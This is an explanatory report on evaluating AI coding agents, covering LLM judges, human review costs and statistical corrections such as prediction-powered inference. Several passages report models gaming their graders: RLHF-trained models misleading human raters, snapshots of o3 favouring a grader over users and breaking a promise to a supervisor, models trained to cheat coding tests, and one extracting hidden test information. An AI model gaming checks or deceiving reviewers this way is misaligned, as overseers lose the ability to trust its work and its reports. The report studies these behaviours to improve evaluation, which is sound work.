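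*DevBench* (2026) describes 31 disagreements between a code judge and people. In 12, the judge rewarded code that the task hadn't called for, such as extra helper functions, while people marked it down. In the other 19, the judge, which couldn't run the code, missed subtle logic errors. Training on such scores might encourage extra code and do little to remove those errors.

The same thing can happen without changing the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's scores. It added a fixed preamble, full of terms the judge favored, to every explanation. The scores rose, although the preamble added no information.

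A better judge only partly solves the problem if the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended tasks using rubrics. Stronger judges gave less credit for criteria the response hadn't met. But even strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

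### Raters who approved more wrong programs

Training a model to win people's approval can fail too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long texts and to solve programming problems. They rewarded answers using models trained on human judgments. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for code, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how their raters checked programs. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

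Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after the model was trained, though the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the raters' false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. On questions about texts, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The incorrect programs also became less readable, with fewer helper functions and more complex branching.

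Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that faults in the training setup inflated these results. The training code cut off most of the texts before the passages needed to answer the questions. When they corrected this and used a newer model, accuracy in one of the question experiments rose from 49% to 72%, and the original problem disappeared. The setup also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't repeat the programming experiment or the human ratings. Raters in the original study did accept more of the trained model's wrong programs, but that study is weak evidence that well-run training would have the same effect.

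### Following the grader instead of the user

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the user wants. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created cases where the two conflict. They took four snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents such as news articles and style guides.

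For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For another copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. They then compared how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when users do), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A positive gap means that the snapshot follows the grader more than the users. The researchers also tested choices of quotation marks and error handling, and cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader grew over the run, whichever party it was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

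In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task. After documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time. With the preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. The rates for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%. Under the formula, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

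These results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But the method gave plausible results on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. For list comprehensions, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for one model and 15 for the other, compared with 33 and 2 for the same models without that training.

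### Models that grade their own family

A model grading code may prefer its own because it is biased or because its code is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by using problems with checkable answers, including short Python tasks. Models that wrote better code were also better judges of code (correlation 0.90), and strong models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were right. But when a large model's own program was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Part of this may be poor judging ability rather than bias, since a model that can't solve a problem will often misjudge anyone's solution. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the effect.

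*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) ran a fairer test on four families of open models, keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. In all four families, the judge gave its own family's answers more support than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The prompts were mostly general and the models are old, but a bias of this size could decide a close comparison between coding agents. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found family bias in GPT and Claude judges, but not in Llama or Mistral judges.

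Removing the model's name from its work probably won't reduce bias much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias.

A grader can also miss faults because it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Song reports in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

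### AI reviews of AI pull requests

This matters for real projects because AI tools increasingly review pull requests written by AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Some pull requests had both kinds of review. GitHub Copilot reviewed its own work in 80% of the same-product cases.

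Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on others'. This doesn't suggest that they review their own work leniently, but the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty. The data also don't show whether the comments were right, or which model each product was using.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested correctness on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer then read the code without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version.

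| Writer | Passed without review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions when it reviewed them, so a model's review of its own work can be useful. But when it reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed only 3 and broke 13. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's solutions helped the most, yet Claude working alone did slightly better at about half the cost. On these problems, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code.

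### Do mixed graders, human checks and tests help?

Developers can combine several graders, but this helps less when the graders' errors are correlated. In the selection example, averaging four graders with unrelated errors would raise the expected quality of the attempt chosen from 16 from 0.71 to 1.16. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would rise only to 0.85, and even an unlimited number of such graders would raise it only to 0.93.

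Experiments also show limited gains from combining different graders. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so a stronger reviewer may explain much of the gain. Song also couldn't confirm that all the records of same-model reviews were unedited. In earlier work cited in *HARVE* (2026), Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that combinations of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Using different kinds of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and models built specifically for making decisions tended to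 make the same errors.

Human checks not used in selection or training can show when a score has stopped tracking quality, as they did for the Remote Labor Index's automated judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, researchers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them on 51.9%. If the full set included those 15 items, with one label each, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

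Tracking such a gap over time is more useful than measuring it once. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. A consistently lenient judge creates a constant gap, so the researchers treat only a widening gap as a sign of gaming. Human checks could work the same way, but Wen's raters were human checkers too, and they missed more errors after the model was trained. Human checkers need enough time and the right tools, and their checks lose value if developers repeatedly use them to choose between models.

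Executable tests are the strongest protection for correctness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing all the tests for a problem, with an average of 34 tests instead of two, correctness improved and wrong programs misled raters far less often. But a faulty test can make good code worse. *COBALT* (2026) found that even recent models often followed incorrect test feedback when revising their code. Models may also exploit the tests. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Version B of the wholesaler's code, with its stray 19, would pass even a complete, secure set of tests.

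## How should scarce human review be combined with cheap graders?

A learned grader can score thousands of patches overnight, but its average score may be wrong by an unknown amount. Evaluators can estimate that amount with a calibration sample, a random set of patches that both people and the grader score. The estimate makes the grader's scores usable, but combining them with human review usually saves fewer reviews than one might expect. A grader whose scores often differ from people's adds little to what the human reviews already show.

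### What human review costs

Suppose maintainers would approve 50% of one agent's patches and 55% of another's. To detect that difference, an evaluator needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

reviews of each agent's work, where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 reviews per agent. A ten-point gap would need only about 380.

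At an assumed 15 minutes each, 1,560 reviews take 390 hours, nearly ten working weeks. METR has used a rate of $150 an hour for skilled technical work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the reviews cost $58,500 per agent.

Review time per item depends heavily on the question. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Consensus* that people spent 200 hours labeling feedback on students' programs. That is about 2.4 minutes for each of roughly 5,060 items. The table applies several review times to the same sample size.

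| What the reviewer judges | Minutes each | Hours for 1,560 | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment on a student's program (Jain and colleagues) | 2.4 | 62 | $9,400 |
| A freelance project (Remote Labor Index) | 11.4 | 296 | $44,000 |
| A pull request (assumed) | 15 | 390 | $58,500 |
| An AI's version of a professional task (GDPval) | 109 | 2,834 | $425,000 |

A detailed rubric requires human effort up front, but people can reuse it. FrontierCode's maintainers spend 40 hours on each task, and that work serves every agent that later attempts it.

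Evaluators can also reduce the number of reviews they need by giving both agents the same tasks, since an unusually hard task then counts against both. If the verdicts on the two agents were unrelated, they would differ on 50% of tasks. If they differ on only 30%, about 930 tasks are enough to detect the five-point gap.

Maintainers may have little time for such studies. TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time* describes a 2026 Linux Foundation report in which AI reduced code-writing time by as much as 52%, while maintainers had more code to review. People described a quarter of pull requests as low-quality "AI slop". Only 61% of respondents said they review code in detail before submitting it, and 21% said more complex tasks take longer with AI. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that an evaluator who wants maintainers' verdicts competes for their time with a growing queue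 of real pull requests. The Linux Foundation wants contributors to take responsibility for testing their code and disclosing their use of AI, which would shift some of the checking away from maintainers.

### Correcting the judge's acceptance rate

One way to correct a judge uses its sensitivity, the share of acceptable patches that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of unacceptable patches that it rejects. Collot and colleagues' formula predicts the acceptance rate that a judge with known error rates will report. Solving that formula for the true rate gives

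true rate = (judge rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 accepts 70% of an agent's patches, the true share of acceptable patches is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. As a check, if 60 of 100 patches are acceptable, the judge accepts 54 of those 60 and 16 of the other 40, for a total of 70.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In practice, nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration sample and gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. It also proposes allocating the calibration labels adaptively, which shortens the interval.

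The interval around the corrected rate can be wide. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 patches and people review 200 others, finding 120 acceptable and 80 unacceptable. The standard error is then 2.7 percentage points for the sensitivity and 5.5 points for the specificity, which leads to a standard error of about 5.6 points for the corrected rate. The 200 human verdicts alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so an evaluator assessing only one agent would do better to ignore the judge.

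The correction is more useful when an evaluator can apply the same error rates to many agents. But it works badly with a weak judge, because the denominator (sensitivity + specificity − 1) becomes small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, the denominator is 0.21. If 92.5% of the work is really acceptable, overestimating the sensitivity by two points lowers the corrected rate by about eight points.

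### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids dividing by a small number. As *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains, it uses a small sample with both human and automated labels to estimate the automated grader's bias. In its basic form,

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the calibration sample.

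Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 patches. People review a random 200. They reject 33 that the judge accepted and accept 9 that it rejected, so they disagree with it on 42 patches, or 21%. The human acceptance rate in the sample differs from the judge's by (9 − 33) / 200 = −12 points, so the estimated share of all patches that people would accept is 70 − 12 = 58%.

The human reviews alone would have a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or 3.5 points. With PPI, it is

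√(0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + (0.21 − 0.12²) / 200) ≈ 3.2 points.

An evaluator would need about 244 human reviews to get the same precision without the judge, so the 10,000 automated verdicts replace about 44 human reviews. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 differences, so judging another 90,000 patches would barely reduce it.

At $37.50 per review, those 44 reviews would cost $1,650, so the judge saves money only if it costs less than about 17 cents per patch. Its cost depends on the model and how much of the repository it reads. If the judge graded only 2,000 patches, it would be worth about 25 extra reviews, and the break-even cost would rise to 47 cents per patch.

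PPI++, a refinement described in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), gets a more precise estimate from the same data by adjusting the weight given to the judge. Basic PPI in effect starts with the human average on the sample and corrects for luck in choosing the sample. If the judge accepts 73% of the sample but 70% of all patches, the sample was probably a little easy, so basic PPI subtracts three points from the human average. A smaller correction is better when the judge is unreliable. In the example with 21% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the standard error to 2.9 points and makes the judge's verdicts as useful as about 94 extra reviews.

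There is still a ceiling. With the best weight and an unlimited number of judged patches, n human reviews are worth

n / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. It is about 0.57 in the example, so 200 reviews can be worth at most 296. They would be worth 220 at a correlation of 0.3 and about 1,050 at 0.9. For the comparison between agents with 50% and 55% approval, a correlation of 0.57 would cut the required reviews from 1,560 to about 1,050 per agent. That is a real saving, but it still leaves more than 260 hours of work.

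Published gains can be just as modest. On one set of tasks in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), earlier PPI methods produced confidence intervals 93% as wide as those from human labels alone, and the paper's own method produced intervals 85% as wide. Narrowing the intervals that much with human labels alone would take about 16% and 38% more labels, respectively.

### When the corrections fail

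A judge can make different errors on a new agent's work. Suppose its specificity was 0.6 on older agents but is 0.4 on a new one, whose faulty patches look more convincing, while its sensitivity is still 0.9. If 60% of the new agent's patches are acceptable, the judge will accept 0.9 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 78%. Correcting with the old specificity gives an estimate of 76%, which removes only 2 points of the 18-point error.

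This happened with the Remote Labor Index's automated judge. Its acceptance rate for GPT-5.5's work, corrected using the judge's error rate on earlier systems, is still at least 15%, more than twice the rate at which people accepted the work.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains why the two corrections differ here. The Rogan–Gladen method lets an evaluator reuse old calibration data, but only if the judge errs in the same way on the new model's output. PPI++ requires human labels for that output, so it costs more but doesn't depend on that assumption.

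A small check of the new agent may miss the problem. Even if the old specificity of 0.6 were known exactly, detecting a fall to 0.4 with 80% power would take about 47 unacceptable patches. If 40% of the agent's patches are unacceptable, people would have to review about 120 patches to find 47 unacceptable ones.

Both corrections also assume that the human verdicts are correct. Suppose the judge is perfect but reviewers get 10% of patches wrong at random, accepting bad ones and rejecting good ones at the same rate. If 60% of patches are acceptable, the judge will report 60% and the reviewers will report 58%. Either correction will then move the estimate from 60% to 58%, and judging more patches will make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

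Consistent strictness is a bigger problem, because correcting a judge to match the reviewers' verdicts also gives it their standard. Including some golden patches, as METR did with its maintainers, would at least show how strict the reviewers are. Having two people review some of the patches would show how much their verdicts vary.

### Fourteen judges and 366 student programs

Jain and colleagues, most of them at the National University of Singapore (NUS), tested whether calibration on known models works for an unfamiliar one. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labeled all the feedback from six of the models and found about 92% of it valid.

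Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback.

Combining the judges helped, but about 9.7% of their outputs were missing or in the wrong format, which weakened a simple majority vote. The table shows the largest error across the six labeled models in estimating the share of a model's feedback that was valid.

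| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing most missing outputs | 4.8 points |
| Rejecting feedback if any 4 of the 14 judges reject it, after repairs | 2.8 points |

The researchers used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so even this voting rule needed calibration. The rule also caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback. Its estimate was close partly because the judges wrongly accepted about as much feedback as they wrongly rejected, which does not protect individual students from bad advice.

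Their other method estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity together with each model's share of valid feedback. It picks the values that best explain how often each judge accepted each model's work, while keeping the estimates close to the known human results. The error was 15.8 points with no human labels, matched that of the best voting rule with one labeled model, and fell to 1.2 points with five.

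Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement over the best vote, but the comparison favors their method. The 2.8 points is the worst error across six models, whereas the 1.2 points is the average of six separate errors, because calibrating on five models leaves only one to test. The models were also very similar, with five of the six producing between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback. Guessing that each model would match the average of the other five, without using any judge, gives an average error of 2.3 points.

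Human review of a random sample of about 290 feedback items from a new model would also give an average error of about 1.2 points, assuming the items are independent. At 2.4 minutes each, that takes roughly 11 hours. Labeling feedback from five models took about 200 hours, so a team starting from scratch would save labor through calibration only after about 18 new models. By then, the judges' error rates might well have changed. Calibration makes much more sense for a team that already has the human labels for other reasons.

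The study's task also differs from reviewing AI-written software. Feedback on a short program has a fairly clear right answer, but reviewers often disagree about whether a patch is maintainable.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A team can instead use the judge's verdict for clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. A case might count as doubtful if the judge's score is near the cut-off, several judges give different verdicts, or the verdict changes when the order of the options is reversed. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes before a merge, but the combined results can be a biased measure of the agent's work.

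For example, suppose a judge grades 1,000 patches and is confident about 800 of them. It accepts 600 of those, including 70 that people would reject, and rejects 200, including 10 that people would accept. People would accept half of the other 200 patches, and the judge is wrong about 40% of those 200. The true acceptance rate is (600 − 70 + 10 + 100) / 1,000 = 64%. The team can have people review 200 patches.

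| Human reviews | Expected estimate | Standard error | Wrong verdicts corrected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 doubtful patches | 70% | 0 points | 80 |
| 150 doubtful, 50 confident | 64% | 3.4 points | 65 |
| 60 doubtful, 140 confident | 64% | 2.2 points | 38 |
| 200 chosen at random, ignoring the judge | 64% | 3.0 points | 32 |

Reviewing only the doubtful patches corrects the most mistakes, but it overstates the agent's acceptance rate by six points. This estimate has no sampling error, so repeating the review would give the same wrong answer. In the two mixed rows, people review random samples of both the doubtful and the confident patches. The team then uses the sample of confident patches to correct the judge's rate for all 800 of them.

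The best split of human reviews depends on their purpose. A team that wants to stop bad merges should mostly review patches graded with low confidence, where each review is four times as likely to find a mistake. A team that wants to measure the agent should mostly review patches graded with high confidence. There are four times as many of these, so even a small error rate among them has a large effect on the total.

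Confident errors are common in the NUS data. The 14 judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid feedback (Jain and colleagues give both 26% and 29%) and unanimously rejected only 2% of it. They unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid feedback. Sending every disagreement to people would therefore mean reviewing roughly 44% of all items and still missing at least a quarter of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that future work could save effort by focusing human labeling on items that divide the judges. Unless people also check a random sample of the items the judges agree on, this approach would miss the errors the judges share.

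Faults like the stray 19 in the wholesaler's version B could go undetected, because a judge that misses one is unlikely to report low confidence.

A separate model may be better at finding doubtful cases than the judge's own confidence. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, on which GPT-5.2 chose the same response as people 68.34% of the time. The researchers trained a classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 would agree with people, so they could use its verdicts selectively. But such a classifier learns from past disagreements and may not recognize a new kind of mistake. The comparisons it filters out also count towards a chatbot's true win rate.

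Evaluators can review some kinds of cases more often than others without biasing the result if they record each item's chance of review and weight the results accordingly. In the second row of the table, a confident patch has a 50 in 800 chance of review, so each one reviewed stands for 16 patches. A doubtful patch has a 150 in 200 chance, so each one reviewed stands for 1.33. No weighting can represent patches that have no chance of review, so evaluators must review some cases that look certain. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* found that grouping items in a broadly similar way gave considerably narrower intervals than ordinary PPI.

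The statistics become harder when earlier results determine what people review next. For example, an evaluator might see that two agents are nearly tied and send the next hundred reviews to that pair. Most PPI methods assume that the choice of what to review doesn't depend on earlier preferences. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* presents a ranking method that remains valid when reviews are chosen this way, even if its working model of people's preferences is wrong.

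### METR's hard-to-score tasks

Some work has no cheap grader that evaluators trust. METR faced this problem in its November 2026 assessment of how well public models do AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs, according to a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

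METR's staff were unusually well placed to judge these evaluation designs, because designing evaluations is their job and they could put a good design to use themselves. They were closer to real clients than the Remote Labor Index's evaluators were. But their scores apply only to the designs they read, so METR needs more staff time to score each new model's designs.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used the dataset of rated conceptual arguments from METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Because the models rate arguments rather than write them, METR can compare every new model with the same human ratings instead of collecting new ones. But this measures a model's ability to judge arguments, which may differ from its ability to produce good ones.

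The results of the design task are hard to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can clear the bar without being useful. Asking a simpler question, such as whether METR would run the evaluation, would make the verdict easier to compare with a client's decision to accept software.

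Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The cost of expert review is one likely reason. If staff scored 20 designs from a model and accepted half, the 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate would run from about 28% to 72%, so a large improvement from one model to the next could go undetected.
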